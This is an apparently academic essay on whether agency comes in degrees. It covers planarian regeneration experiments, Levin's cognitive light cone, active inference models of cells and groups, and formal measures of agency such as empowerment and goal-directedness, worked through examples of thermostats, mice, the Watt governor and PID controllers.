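Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece cut from the middle has to rebuild its brain, so its cells cannot be following instructions from the head. In an experiment published in 2017, Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues kept such pieces for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the others grew into normal-looking worms.

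The researchers then cut up the normal-looking worms in plain water, and again about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads, which suggests that the treatment had affected these worms too. The pattern of voltages across their cells differed from that of untreated worms, but the distribution of their stem cells and the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail did not. When the researchers reversed the electrical change, later pieces regrew normally. The brief treatment had therefore changed what the worms would grow after an injury without altering their genes.

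This behaviour does not need an agent, because a switch that holds its position can produce it. If the voltage pattern can maintain itself in more than one form and biases a wound towards growing a head or a tail, octanol could move the pattern from one form to another, where it would stay. The proportion of two-headed worms fits this explanation well, because a switch left near its tipping point could produce either one head or two, whereas a worm that had stored the goal of having two heads should pursue it every time.

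The experiment shows that planarians have a resettable target, which Levin's axis of persuadability attributes to simple homeostatic circuits. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) go further and call the voltage pattern a representation of a counterfactual state, because it determines how many heads the worm would grow if injured, not how many it has. But a thermostat's setting can also differ from the room's temperature, so this difference does not show that planarians have more than a resettable target.

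Another planarian experiment is harder to explain with a switch. In water containing barium, which blocks potassium channels, the worms' heads degenerate. Within a week or two they grow new heads that tolerate barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. Seifert and colleagues point out that planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, and that their cells do not multiply fast enough for the solution to arise by natural selection among them. The cells may be responding to the abnormal voltage, using a response that evolved for other stresses that also cause it. If so, other ways of producing the same voltage should activate the same genes. If each disturbance instead led to a different and suitable response, the case for problem-solving would be much stronger.

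### Levin's cognitive light cone

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Levin proposed comparing agents by how far their largest goals extend in space and time. He later called this range an agent's cognitive light cone. A bacterium tries to improve conditions near it over the next few moments. Levin writes in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that a person can pursue planet-wide goals that will be reached long after the person's death.

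Cells can act on a larger scale by joining together. A kidney tubule in a newt normally has about eight cells around its circumference. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer of them formed a tubule of the same width, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around to form the tubule. Levin's framework treats the width as a goal of the tissue because the tissue reaches it in different ways. A less ambitious explanation is that something in the tissue regulates the width directly and the number of cells changes as a result, as a heater runs longer in a bigger room.

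Levin uses the same idea to explain cancer. In his account, cells that lose their electrical connections to the rest of the body return to the single-celled goals of feeding and multiplying. According to Seifert and colleagues, such cells are no more selfish than others, but their selves have become smaller. On this view, a cell's agency depends on its connections, so the same cell can belong to a larger agent at one time and not at another.

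The light cone is hard to use as a ranking for two reasons. First, a goal can be large in space but short in time, so there is no obvious way to rank a goal that covers a continent for a day against one that covers a garden for a century. Second, Levin's collaborators define the size of a goal differently. Seifert and colleagues count the largest goal that an agent can represent and work towards, while Chis-Ciure and Levin count what it can reliably achieve. Someone campaigning for world peace therefore has a very large light cone by the first definition but a modest one by the second.

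Levin (2022) places a system on the axis of persuadability by finding the most efficient way to predict and control it. Nobody could produce a two-headed planarian by directing every cell, but exposure to octanol for three days sometimes produces one. The efficient approach is therefore to treat the worm as having a target that researchers can reset. This rule could count against attributing agency if talk of goals did not lead to better interventions than ordinary biochemistry.

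However, the result depends on what the experimenter knows. Before anyone discovered the role of the voltages, surgery would have been the best way to change a planarian's shape, and the worm would have ranked lower. Seifert and colleagues accept this and regard goals as interpretations by observers, which raises the question of whether the agency belongs to the system at all. The rule and the light cone can also rank systems differently. A program that keeps every building in a city at a comfortable temperature all year has a larger goal than a dog, but it ranks lower under the rule because someone can change its goal by typing in a number.

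### Cells that infer their place

Levin and Friston combined their approaches in 2015 in *Knowing one's place*, with Biswa Sengupta and Giovanni Pezzulo. They simulated undifferentiated cells that all have the same generative model, which stands for their shared genes. The model predicts which signals a cell should sense at each place in the finished body. Each cell starts without information about which place is its own. It lowers its free energy by inferring its place from the signals it receives and by moving to where those signals match the model's predictions.

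For example, suppose the model gives a strong chemical signal a probability of 0.8 at the head end and 0.1 at the tail end. A cell that senses the signal raises its belief that it is at the head end from 0.5 to 0.89. It then releases the signals that the model predicts for a head cell, which give its neighbours evidence about their positions. Each cell's expectations are met only when the others are in place, so the group settles into the target shape.

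The simulation shows how the behaviour of small parts could produce a large-scale goal, and it gives a precise meaning to the claim that cells "know" the body's shape. It does not show that real cells calculate this way. The modellers also wrote the target shape into every cell, so the simulation explains how a group of cells can reach a target but not how evolution or an electrical pattern encodes one.

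Chris Fields and Levin generalised the idea in 2022, describing systems as navigating many kinds of space besides the one animals move about in. A planarian in barium moves through a space of gene activity, with one dimension for each gene, and a regenerating limb moves through a space of possible shapes. Following William James, they treat intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and they model it mathematically as the minimisation of variational free energy. That mathematics also fits stones and thermostats, so it cannot be used to rank systems. They have to be ranked by how many different obstacles they can get round.

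Unlike temporal depth, the light cone depends on how far away in time the goal is, whether or not the system looks ahead to it. If a planarian fragment takes two weeks to rebuild its body by correcting one error after another, its goal is two weeks away, but it may have no temporal depth. A fragment without temporal depth would not be an agent under Friston's 2018 criterion, but it would rank fairly high among cellular systems in Levin's framework.

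The approaches also treat change differently. Active inference describes an organism as keeping itself in its characteristic states. Chis-Ciure and Levin include surprise minimisation among the abilities of living tissue, but they add exploration and a drive towards metamorphosis. A caterpillar that became a butterfly to avoid surprise would need a model in which it already expected to become one. One can always write such a model, but then the expectation explains the change and free energy adds little.

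### Agents made of agents

If cells and bodies both have goals, agency can exist at several scales at once. A simple example is a biofilm, a dense colony of bacteria. Cells at the edge have the best access to food and could starve those in the middle. Waves of potassium ions carry electrical signals that coordinate feeding across the colony, so that enough food reaches the interior. Seifert and colleagues conclude that the biofilm acts as a single organism. But negative feedback could also get food to the interior without a colony-level goal, if hungry cells in the middle release a signal that reduces feeding at the edge.

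*As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to compare a group's generative model with those of its members. The simulated groups had 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members and played a game with three levers, one of which produced the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the others 20%. A sensory unit passed the latest outcome to the members. Each member voted for a lever, and an active unit pulled each lever with a probability equal to that lever's share of the votes. The researchers then treated the group as a single player and fitted an active inference model to what it sensed and did, estimating its action precision, meaning how consistently it took the action it rated best.

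When all members had the same precision, the group had that precision too. When the members' precision varied, the group's precision rose with their average, though less than proportionally. Two other changes had larger effects. When the group always chose the lever with the most votes, it became much more precise than its members. It became much less precise when the members wanted different outcomes, although each still pursued its own preference.

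The voting rule strongly affects how decisive a group looks. Suppose each member chooses the best of three levers half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. With proportional voting, the group also chooses the best lever half the time. If the lever with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random, a group of four chooses the best lever 59% of the time, and a group of 100 does so more than 99% of the time. The group then looks more decisive than any member only because its members' errors cancel out.

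These results count against any simple rule for deriving a group's agency from that of its parts. They also show that a group whose members have opposed preferences can look like a single player that chooses at random. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that a player with no preferences would look the same. An observer would have to look inside the group to tell the two apart.

The study does not establish that groups are agents in their own right. The researchers arranged the group's Markov blanket by hand and chose the kind of model to fit to it. The members already knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn, and the group faced the same task as each of its members. Stronger evidence would come from a group that pursued a goal none of its members had, as Levin claims cells do when they build an organ. Waade and colleagues propose applying their method to simulated ant colonies and shoals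 of fish, where the boundary would be less artificial.

The view that agents are nested inside larger agents also assumes that control is hierarchical. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, agree that all organisms make decisions, but they hold that these decisions come from many control mechanisms arranged in a "heterarchy", with no single mechanism at the top. Such an organism may regulate its feeding flexibly and its temperature rigidly. Assigning it one degree of agency would then hide differences that biologists want to understand.

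### Do "cognition" and "agency" stretch this far?

Fred Adams argued in 2018 that researchers who attribute learning, memory and decisions to cells use these words in a looser sense than psychologists do. On his view, real cognition requires representations that are about something, can be mistaken, and present their object in a particular way. For example, someone can want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet the woman next door, even if she is the mayor.

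Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that basic forms of these features exist in developing tissue. They say that the planarian's voltage pattern is about a future body, and that development can go wrong because cells misread such patterns. Their argument is strongest on error, although even that evidence is ambiguous. An *E. coli* cell that swims towards an indigestible chemical may have mistaken it for food, or may have correctly detected a molecule that fits its receptor. They say less about whether a cell can represent one thing in two ways. Adams's objection also concerns cognition more than agency, since Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent without requiring it to represent anything.

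In a 2021 review, Ignacio Loy and colleagues objected that the experimental evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms, in which an organism learns that one event signals another, is limited and partly unreplicated. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction but remain optimistic, partly because no clear line separates habituation from more complex learning. That may be true, but it does not make up for an experiment that fails to replicate. The evidence for habituation in slime moulds is better than the evidence for association, and a graded account should be able to reflect the difference.

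Carrie Figdor objects that fitting the same mathematical model to "memory" in a bacterium and a mammal does not show how the ability evolved. They may have inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, as birds and insects did with wings. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims partly agree. They note that biofilms and neurons both use potassium channels in forms of memory, but that a shared component does not show that the two kinds of memory have a common origin. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that attributions of cognition should be judged by whether they lead to new discoveries. This is a reasonable defence of using words like "memory" in the laboratory, but it does not answer Figdor's question about evolutionary origins. That question may matter less for degrees of agency, because an organism can have an ability regardless of how the ability evolved.

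Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims prefer not to decide in advance whether all organisms have cognition or only those with neurons. If all organisms have it by definition, no experiment could find one without it, and the main puzzle about the origin of cognition becomes how life began. They recommend working definitions that researchers revise as results come in, and more attention to differences between organisms as well as similarities. Some advocates of basal cognition hope for a paradigm shift in cognitive science, but Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims expect the field to become an ordinary part of comparative research.

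## Can a degree of agency be measured?

Biologists can compare the memory of a slime mould with that of a worm without agreeing on how much agency either has. To settle that, they would need a measure of agency that applies to both. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) proposes empowerment, which is measured in bits. Friston is a co-author, as is Daniel Polani, who introduced empowerment in 2005 with Alexander Klyubin and Chrystopher Nehaniv.

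### Three criteria and one number

Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, Wilson and colleagues define agency as the capacity for actions that meet three criteria. An action is intentional if it rests on the agent's own beliefs and desires, rational if it follows from the agent's understanding of the world, and explainable if an observer can trace it to those beliefs and desires as its causes. Turning on the light to get to the fridge meets all three criteria when a person does it because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen.

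An active inference planner also meets them, because of how modellers build it. Its probabilities for hidden states serve as beliefs, its prior over outcomes as desires, and a fixed rule derives its actions from the two. Anyone with access to the model can trace how its beliefs and desires led to an action. Wilson and colleagues add that such an agent always chooses rationally given its model, so any strange behaviour must come from false beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions.

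This makes the criteria a poor scale, since a planner that looks one step ahead meets them as fully as one that looks a hundred steps ahead. They are also hard to apply to an animal, because nobody wrote its model down. Wilson and colleagues therefore use empowerment for the grading:

empowerment = max I(A; O).

Here A is the agent's next action, O is the observation that follows, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum runs over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a sender can get through to a receiver. The sender here is the agent's action, and the receiver is the agent's later observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one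 because it can bring about more outcomes.

In simple cases one can find the maximum by counting. If an agent has n actions and no two of them can lead to the same observation, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. Actions with identical consequences count as one.

### Counting actions in a maze

The test is a simplified version of the T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese, the other gives a shock, and a cue reads "left" or "right" to show where the cheese is. The agent makes two moves, and each time it can go left, go right or visit the cue. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave and receives the same observation again whatever it does. The agent evaluates only its next move, but it visits the cue first because the cue provides one bit of information.

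At the start, going left leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability, and so does going right, so the agent cannot tell these two actions apart by their results. Visiting the cue leads to one of two readings, which neither arm can produce. The agent therefore has two distinguishable options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

Suppose the agent goes right and finds the cheese. All three actions now lead to more cheese, so there is only one distinguishable action, and the empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. The result is the same if the agent gets the shock.

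If the agent visits the cue instead and reads "right", it knows that going right leads to cheese, going left leads to a shock, and staying with the cue gives the same reading again. The three actions have distinguishable outcomes, so the empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, the maximum for three actions.

Wilson and colleagues call these values intermediate, low and high agency, and conclude that exploration increases empowerment. They also suggest that the score indicates which ways of governing an AI system would work.

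### One agent in three places

The three values belong to one agent at different points in a single task. They are good evidence that agency, measured this way, depends on the situation. They are much weaker evidence about how two systems differ, and the paper gives no values for agents with different models. Comparing systems would require a rule for combining the values from different situations. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers one such rule, which averages the information between actions and later states over the states that an agent meets while following its own policy.

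The scores also don't match success well. An agent that visits the cue and then eats the cheese ends with 0 bits, the same as one that walks into the shock. If the game were longer, an agent that maximized only empowerment would stay at the cue and never eat.

Part of the increase from 1 to 1.585 bits comes from a change in the agent's knowledge. If the cheese is on the right, going right always leads to cheese, going left always leads to a shock, and visiting the cue always gives the reading "right". The three actions therefore have different results from the beginning, and an observer who knew where the cheese was would calculate the agent's empowerment as 1.585 bits before it had moved.

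Wilson and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about those effects. They say the two are the same here because they gave the agent the true probabilities. That holds only if objective empowerment averages over both possible locations of the cheese.

A second distinction is between potential and actual empowerment. Potential empowerment assumes that the agent is free to choose actions in any proportions, while actual empowerment counts only what it would do given its preferences. Polani's example is a footballer, who can send the ball almost anywhere but has only one real option in front of an open goal. The figures for the maze measure potential empowerment. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that loves cheese always has an actual empowerment of zero, because it always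 does the same thing in a given situation, so its action there carries no information.

A toy agent that picks one of the three moves at random would score higher on the actual version of the measure. At the start it goes into an arm two thirds of the time and to the cue one third of the time, which gives 0.92 bits. The actual version therefore ranks an aimless system above a determined one, and the potential version ignores preferences. Wilson and colleagues would prefer a measure of what an agent can really do, given both its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but they do not have a workable definition.

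The score also depends on how the modeller divides up the observations. In the T-maze that comes with pymdp, a software library for active inference, there are 24 possible observations, each combining one of four positions, one of three rewards and one of two contexts. The agent can always see where it is, so every action has a distinct result. Its empowerment is therefore at the maximum from the start, and visiting the cue cannot raise it. If the agent in the simplified maze could sense only whether it had cheese, its empowerment would be 0.32 bits at the start and 1 bit after it learned where the cheese was.

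Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. In the pymdp maze, this means counting rewards and ignoring positions, which restores the original pattern. But the score would then change whenever the agent gained preferences about another kind of observation, even if its abilities stayed the same.

A modeller also has to decide what counts as an action. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a preprint about a very simple simulated world, includes a system driven by an outside schedule, like a lamp on a timer. The system appears to have 1 bit of empowerment if the modeller treats the schedule as the system's choice, but it has none if the modeller correctly treats the schedule as part of the surroundings.

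### Is it better described as an agent or as a device?

Researchers outside active inference have proposed other measures, several of them inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation that uses only a record of what a system received and what it did. One hypothesis is that the system is a device, which responds to its input by a rule. The other is that it is an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional errors. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

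P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

One test compared two hypotheses about a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, that it was a device or that it was an agent. The device hypothesis covered every rule for choosing the next move based on the last move and the contents of the square ahead. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent.

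In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds that it was an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to one. These odds were higher than in the efficient run because the longer journey provided more evidence. The odds measure confidence that a system is an agent, which is different from its degree of agency, just as confidence that someone is tall is different from her height.

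The observer's assumptions also matter. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed that its goal could change would conclude that the triangle was an agent, while one who did not would conclude that it was a device.

Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as on a knife edge, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Suppose an observer applies their formulas to 20 readings, ten cold and ten warm, where the thermostat heated after every cold reading and no warm one. Under the device hypothesis, the observer has to learn the response to each kind of reading separately, and this record has a probability of 1/121. Under the agent hypothesis, if the observer considers three goals equally likely (a comfortable room, the hottest possible room and the coldest possible room), the probability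 is about 1/63. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 0.66.

For the same thermostat, the probability falls to 0.37 if the observer considers ten possible goals, only one of which fits the record. If the observer keeps those ten goals and collects 1,000 readings, half of them cold, it rises to 0.96.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a record of behaviour can be misleading. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

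Their example is a mouse on an icy track with three squares. It starts in the middle and ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.70. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, that probability falls to 0.30. A mouse that learns about the change and starts heading left is an agent.

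The method needs experiments in which the system can learn about a change before it settles on a policy. An experimenter who moves the cheese once, without warning, learns nothing about whether the mouse would adapt. The method uses a full set of these experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them. It therefore identifies the agents in a system but doesn't measure their degree of agency.

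A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever created it. The same reasoning seems to apply to the *E. coli* that evolved a weaker response to warming, because the population adapted but no single cell did.

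### How well does a goal predict what a system does?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to prediction but produce a graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. Suppose that a system chooses among n options and may be pursuing some goal, described by a utility function. The method predicts that the system will choose option d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for how reliably it pursues the goal. It then finds the β that predicts the system's behaviour best and compares the result with random guessing:

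goal-directedness = max E[ln P(d | s)] − ln(1/n),

where the maximum runs over β and E is the average over what the system actually does.

A mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and its average is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

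A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one also scores 0.69 per decision if its goal is a comfortable room. One wired backwards, which heats only warm rooms, gets the same score because its behaviour is just as predictable from that goal, even though it works against it. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest that one could give such systems negative scores. A thermostat stuck in the "on" position scores zero for comfort when cold and warm readings are equally common, but 0.69 for making the room as hot as possible.

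The measure depends on which goals the researcher considers. MacDermott and colleagues scored an agent in a grid with a cliff, wind and a reward for reaching a corner. The agent made a random move one time in ten. It scored 2.4 with respect to the reward they had written, and 26.1 when they let a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour. If the search may include goals about the system's own actions, any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can always be described as doing what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables outside the system, such as its position or the temperature of the room.

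Scores also grow with the size of the problem. A thermostat that makes ten decisions in a row can score 6.9, ten times the score of the perfect mouse, which makes only one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and more decisions provide more evidence. The method also requires the researcher to try other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible with a wild animal.

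### Information that a system needs to persist

In all these measures, an observer or a designer supplies the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, take the goal from the system itself, by assuming that its goal is to continue existing. They ask how long a system would last if its correlation with its surroundings were scrambled. A rock moved to another field would last about as long as before, so any correlation between the rock and its original field doesn't help it persist. The same is true of a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean. A bird that had hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die in an unfamiliar forest, because its information about its surroundings helps keep it alive.

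In their model, a food-seeking system starts with full information about which of five places holds the food, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Three of the places are close enough for it to eat immediately, so it only needs to distinguish these three, as a group, from each of the other two. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, that takes 1.37 bits. They define this as semantic information, the information that is meaningful to the system, and suggest that the more of it a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent.

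This comes closer to Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that norms arise from the system's own organisation. But survival is a narrow norm. An astronomer's knowledge of distant galaxies would count as meaningless because it contributes nothing to her survival. Information that leads someone into a burning house to rescue a child would have negative value, as it would for a bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

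An ordinary thermostat scores close to zero, since swapping thermostats between rooms would hardly affect how many are still intact a year later. The same model would score higher in a mountain hut where frost would crack the casing, because it would need its thermometer reading to survive the winter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their measure depends on the boundary, the timescale and the initial conditions. They suggest that one could choose these less subjectively by looking for the combination that gives the highest score. That would help to find candidates for agency, but it would also make every system look as much like an agent as possible.

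The table compares the five approaches. The thermostat results come from applying each method to the simple cases above, except for the verdict of Kenton and colleagues, which is their own.

| Approach | What it needs to know | What it returns | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (Wilson and colleagues) | How likely each observation is after each action | Bits | 1 bit, if the next reading shows whether the heating was on |
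| Agents and devices (Orseau and colleagues) | A record of behaviour, with lists of possible goals and rules | A probability | Between 0.37 and 0.96, depending on the goals considered and the length of the record |
| Causal discovery (Kenton and colleagues) | Experiments that change what actions do | Yes or no, with a map of decisions and objectives | No, unless the system includes its designers |
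| Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | The system's policy, its environment and the possible goals | Nats | 0.69 for each decision, the maximum |
| Information needed to persist (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | How the system and its surroundings change together, with a boundary and a timescale | Bits | Close to zero in an ordinary room |

### Does every measurement need a frame of reference?

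Partly to explain results like these, Abel and colleagues claim that agency is relative to a frame. They take four properties that an agent must have, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that nobody can establish any of them without first making a choice.

An agent needs a boundary, but a learning program can have several. For example, the boundary can include or exclude the random number generator that the program uses to explore, and this choice can change which policy is best. An agent must also be the source of its actions. A wall hit by a wrecking ball falls over, but the movement starts with the ball. Identifying the source requires a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's result depends on the variables in the model.

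The third property is having goals. Abel and colleagues rely on an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If a system values every outcome equally, everything it could do is optimal, so this empty goal is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers can rule out some goals by preferring simple or useful explanations, but that preference is also a choice. The fourth property is adaptation. A thermostat adapts if adapting means any change of output in response to input, but not if its rule has to change. Since a system has agency only if it has all four properties, and each of them depends on a choice, agency depends on those choices too.

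The premises of this argument are weaker than its conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries and that the choice of variables sometimes changes the verdict. Some systems could still get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. A rock that blocks a pipe may be one, since it is hard to find variables under which it would adapt to a wider pipe.

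Although someone has to choose where to draw a system's boundary, the choice need not be arbitrary. An engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat will cope with a new heater has a good reason to draw the boundary around the device alone. A historian of technology may have an equally good reason to include the people who designed it, and will get a different answer because the system is different.

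The argument is a bigger problem for comparisons between systems. To rank a bacterium, a thermostat and a person, an observer has to choose a frame for each, and there is no agreed way to make those choices comparable. If the observer counts ten possible readings for the thermostat and a million possible sensations for the person, the person may score higher on empowerment only because the observer made finer distinctions.

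### Do any two measures agree?

None of these papers takes a set of systems, ranks them by two independent measures and compares the orders. MacDermott and colleagues come closest, in an appendix about Kenton and colleagues' method. They show that essentially the same causal model of a mouse can include or omit separate variables for the rules behind its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only in the version with those variables, while the goal-directedness score is the same for both. Tsiokos calculates several quantities in one simulated world but intends them to measure different things, such as whether a system lasts and whether it can make a difference.

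There is also a mathematical reason to expect disagreement. Abel, Bowling and colleagues define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, and show that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment, but they also prove that the two can be in tension. For example, if past readings fully determine a thermostat's actions, those actions add no information about the next reading beyond what the past readings already contain. The thermostat's plasticity can be high, but its empowerment is zero unless one also counts what a different controller could have done with the same heater.

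Even two very simple systems can swap rank when the criterion for agency changes. An example is a thermostat that never makes a mistake and a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, but learns to do otherwise if its moves begin to have different effects. The thermostat scores higher on goal-directedness, at 0.69 to the mouse's 0.19. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the mouse is an agent and the thermostat is not. Both have a potential empowerment of 1 bit, because each has two actions with distinguishable results.

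## Is the agency in the system or in the observer's description?

If a thermostat can rank above a mouse on one measure of agency and below it on another, the rankings may reflect the measures more than the thermostat. This doubt applies especially to active inference because the free energy principle, as stated in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), covers self-organising systems of any type and scale.

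Suppose, the objection goes, that everyone agrees a steam engine's governor infers nothing and has no aims of its own. If someone can still write its equations as minimising free energy, then such a description fits both things that infer and things that don't, so the fact that it fits a bacterium or a person is no evidence that they infer or act. They may well do both, but we would have to show it in another way.

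In the literature, some defenders of the theory answer that the governor does infer in some minimal sense, and others that the theory only ever claimed that systems behave as if they infer. These answers have different consequences for graded agency.

### A governor that expects an angle

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can regulate something without computing anything, and that cognition might work the same way.

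Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, rewrote this device as an active inference agent. The agent observes the angle of the arms, ψ, which depends on a hidden state x of the engine. It expects x to return to the angle ψ₀ at which the arms balance under the current load:

ψ = x + noise

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise

The number α sets how fast the agent expects this return to be. If μ is the agent's best estimate of x, and μ′ its estimate of how fast x is changing, the free energy is, apart from constants,

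F = ½ [π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²].

The first term penalises a mismatch between the observed and the estimated angle, and the second a mismatch between the estimate and the expected return to balance. The precisions π₁ and π₂ are the inverse variances of the two noise terms. Baltieri and colleagues then assume that α is very large. The second term dominates, μ settles at ψ₀, and lowering F by acting gives

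da/dt = −c π₁(ψ − ψ₀),

where c is the effect of the action on the angle. If one sets π₁ to k/I and c to sin ψ₀, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the position of the arms to the engine's torque, this becomes the textbook equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium. For example, suppose the arms balance at 30 degrees and k/I is 2 in suitable units. When the arms are 0.1 radians too high, both equations give a rate of change of −0.1.

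The match is exact, but we learn little about governors from the assumptions behind it. With a very large α, the estimate no longer responds to the observations. The balls can fly far outwards while the agent "believes" they are at the balance angle, so the description includes action but not perception. The precision is also odd, because doubling the flywheel's inertia halves the precision of the governor's "sense" of the angle, although nothing about the arms has changed.

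Baltieri and colleagues themselves draw the sceptical conclusion that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be "a category mistake", because the model's noise terms express an observer's uncertainty. They compare this to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before applying Coulomb's law. They also note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment, and they suggest Barandiaran and colleagues' interactional asymmetry as a more principled way to decide which is the agent.

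*When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the governor computes. It argues that a physical device computes when something uses it to obtain the result of an abstract calculation. This requires a reliable match between the device's states and the steps of the calculation, and a user, which need not be conscious or even alive. The governor's user is the engine, which stands in for the people who want it to run steadily. The paper rejects the view that everything computes, but concludes that thermostats, governors and all other control systems do so to "some degree".

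This does not make the governor an agent. If it computes on behalf of an engine that stands in for a factory owner, the goal belongs to the owner. Horsman and colleagues could be right about computation, and Baltieri and colleagues could also be right that the governor has no model of its own.

### Cruise control and the difference a mechanism makes

The governor is a historical curiosity, but the same translation works for the most common controllers in industry. A PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative) compares a reading with a set point and responds to the error e:

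u = k₁e + k₂ ∫e dt + k₃ de/dt.

The first term corrects the present error, the second corrects errors that persist, and the third damps rapid changes. The gains k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the strength of each. More than 90% of industrial controllers are of this kind, with or without the third term.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived a PID controller from free energy. The set point becomes the agent's prior expectation, and the gains become the precisions of its senses. They simulated a car meant to travel at 10 km/h despite disturbances such as wind. Its controller did not represent the wind and wrongly assumed that an action changes every sensed quantity by the same amount. With α set to 100,000, its estimate of the speed stayed close to 10 km/h whatever the speedometer showed. The controller still brought the car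 back to the right speed, so good control is not evidence of an accurate model. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) makes a similar connection in more general mathematics, interpreting the average internal and active states as a controller with a matrix of gains.

The translation did have a practical use. Engineers find it hard to choose the gains, and Baltieri and Buckley used free energy to derive a rule for adjusting them during operation. Apart from a damping term, the rule moves each precision towards the inverse of the squared error, so if the squared error averages 4, the precision moves towards 0.25. In the simulation, the retuned controller dealt with a disturbance faster but was more sensitive to noise in its readings, and the car's speed varied more.

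An engineer sets the gain in an ordinary controller, but the retuning controller also contains a variable that tracks the size of its own errors. Changing that variable by hand would change how the car responds, so at least one part of the generative model corresponds to something in the device.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, describe this as the difference between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its engine, whereas a brain that generates predictions and corrects them has a model. They think the difference is a matter of degree, and that we can justifiably say a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. The retuning controller passes this test because, after a long stretch of small errors, it should respond more strongly to the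 next gust, and an ordinary controller should not. Levin's rule about goals is similar, but this test requires a variable inside the system as well as a useful way of describing the system.

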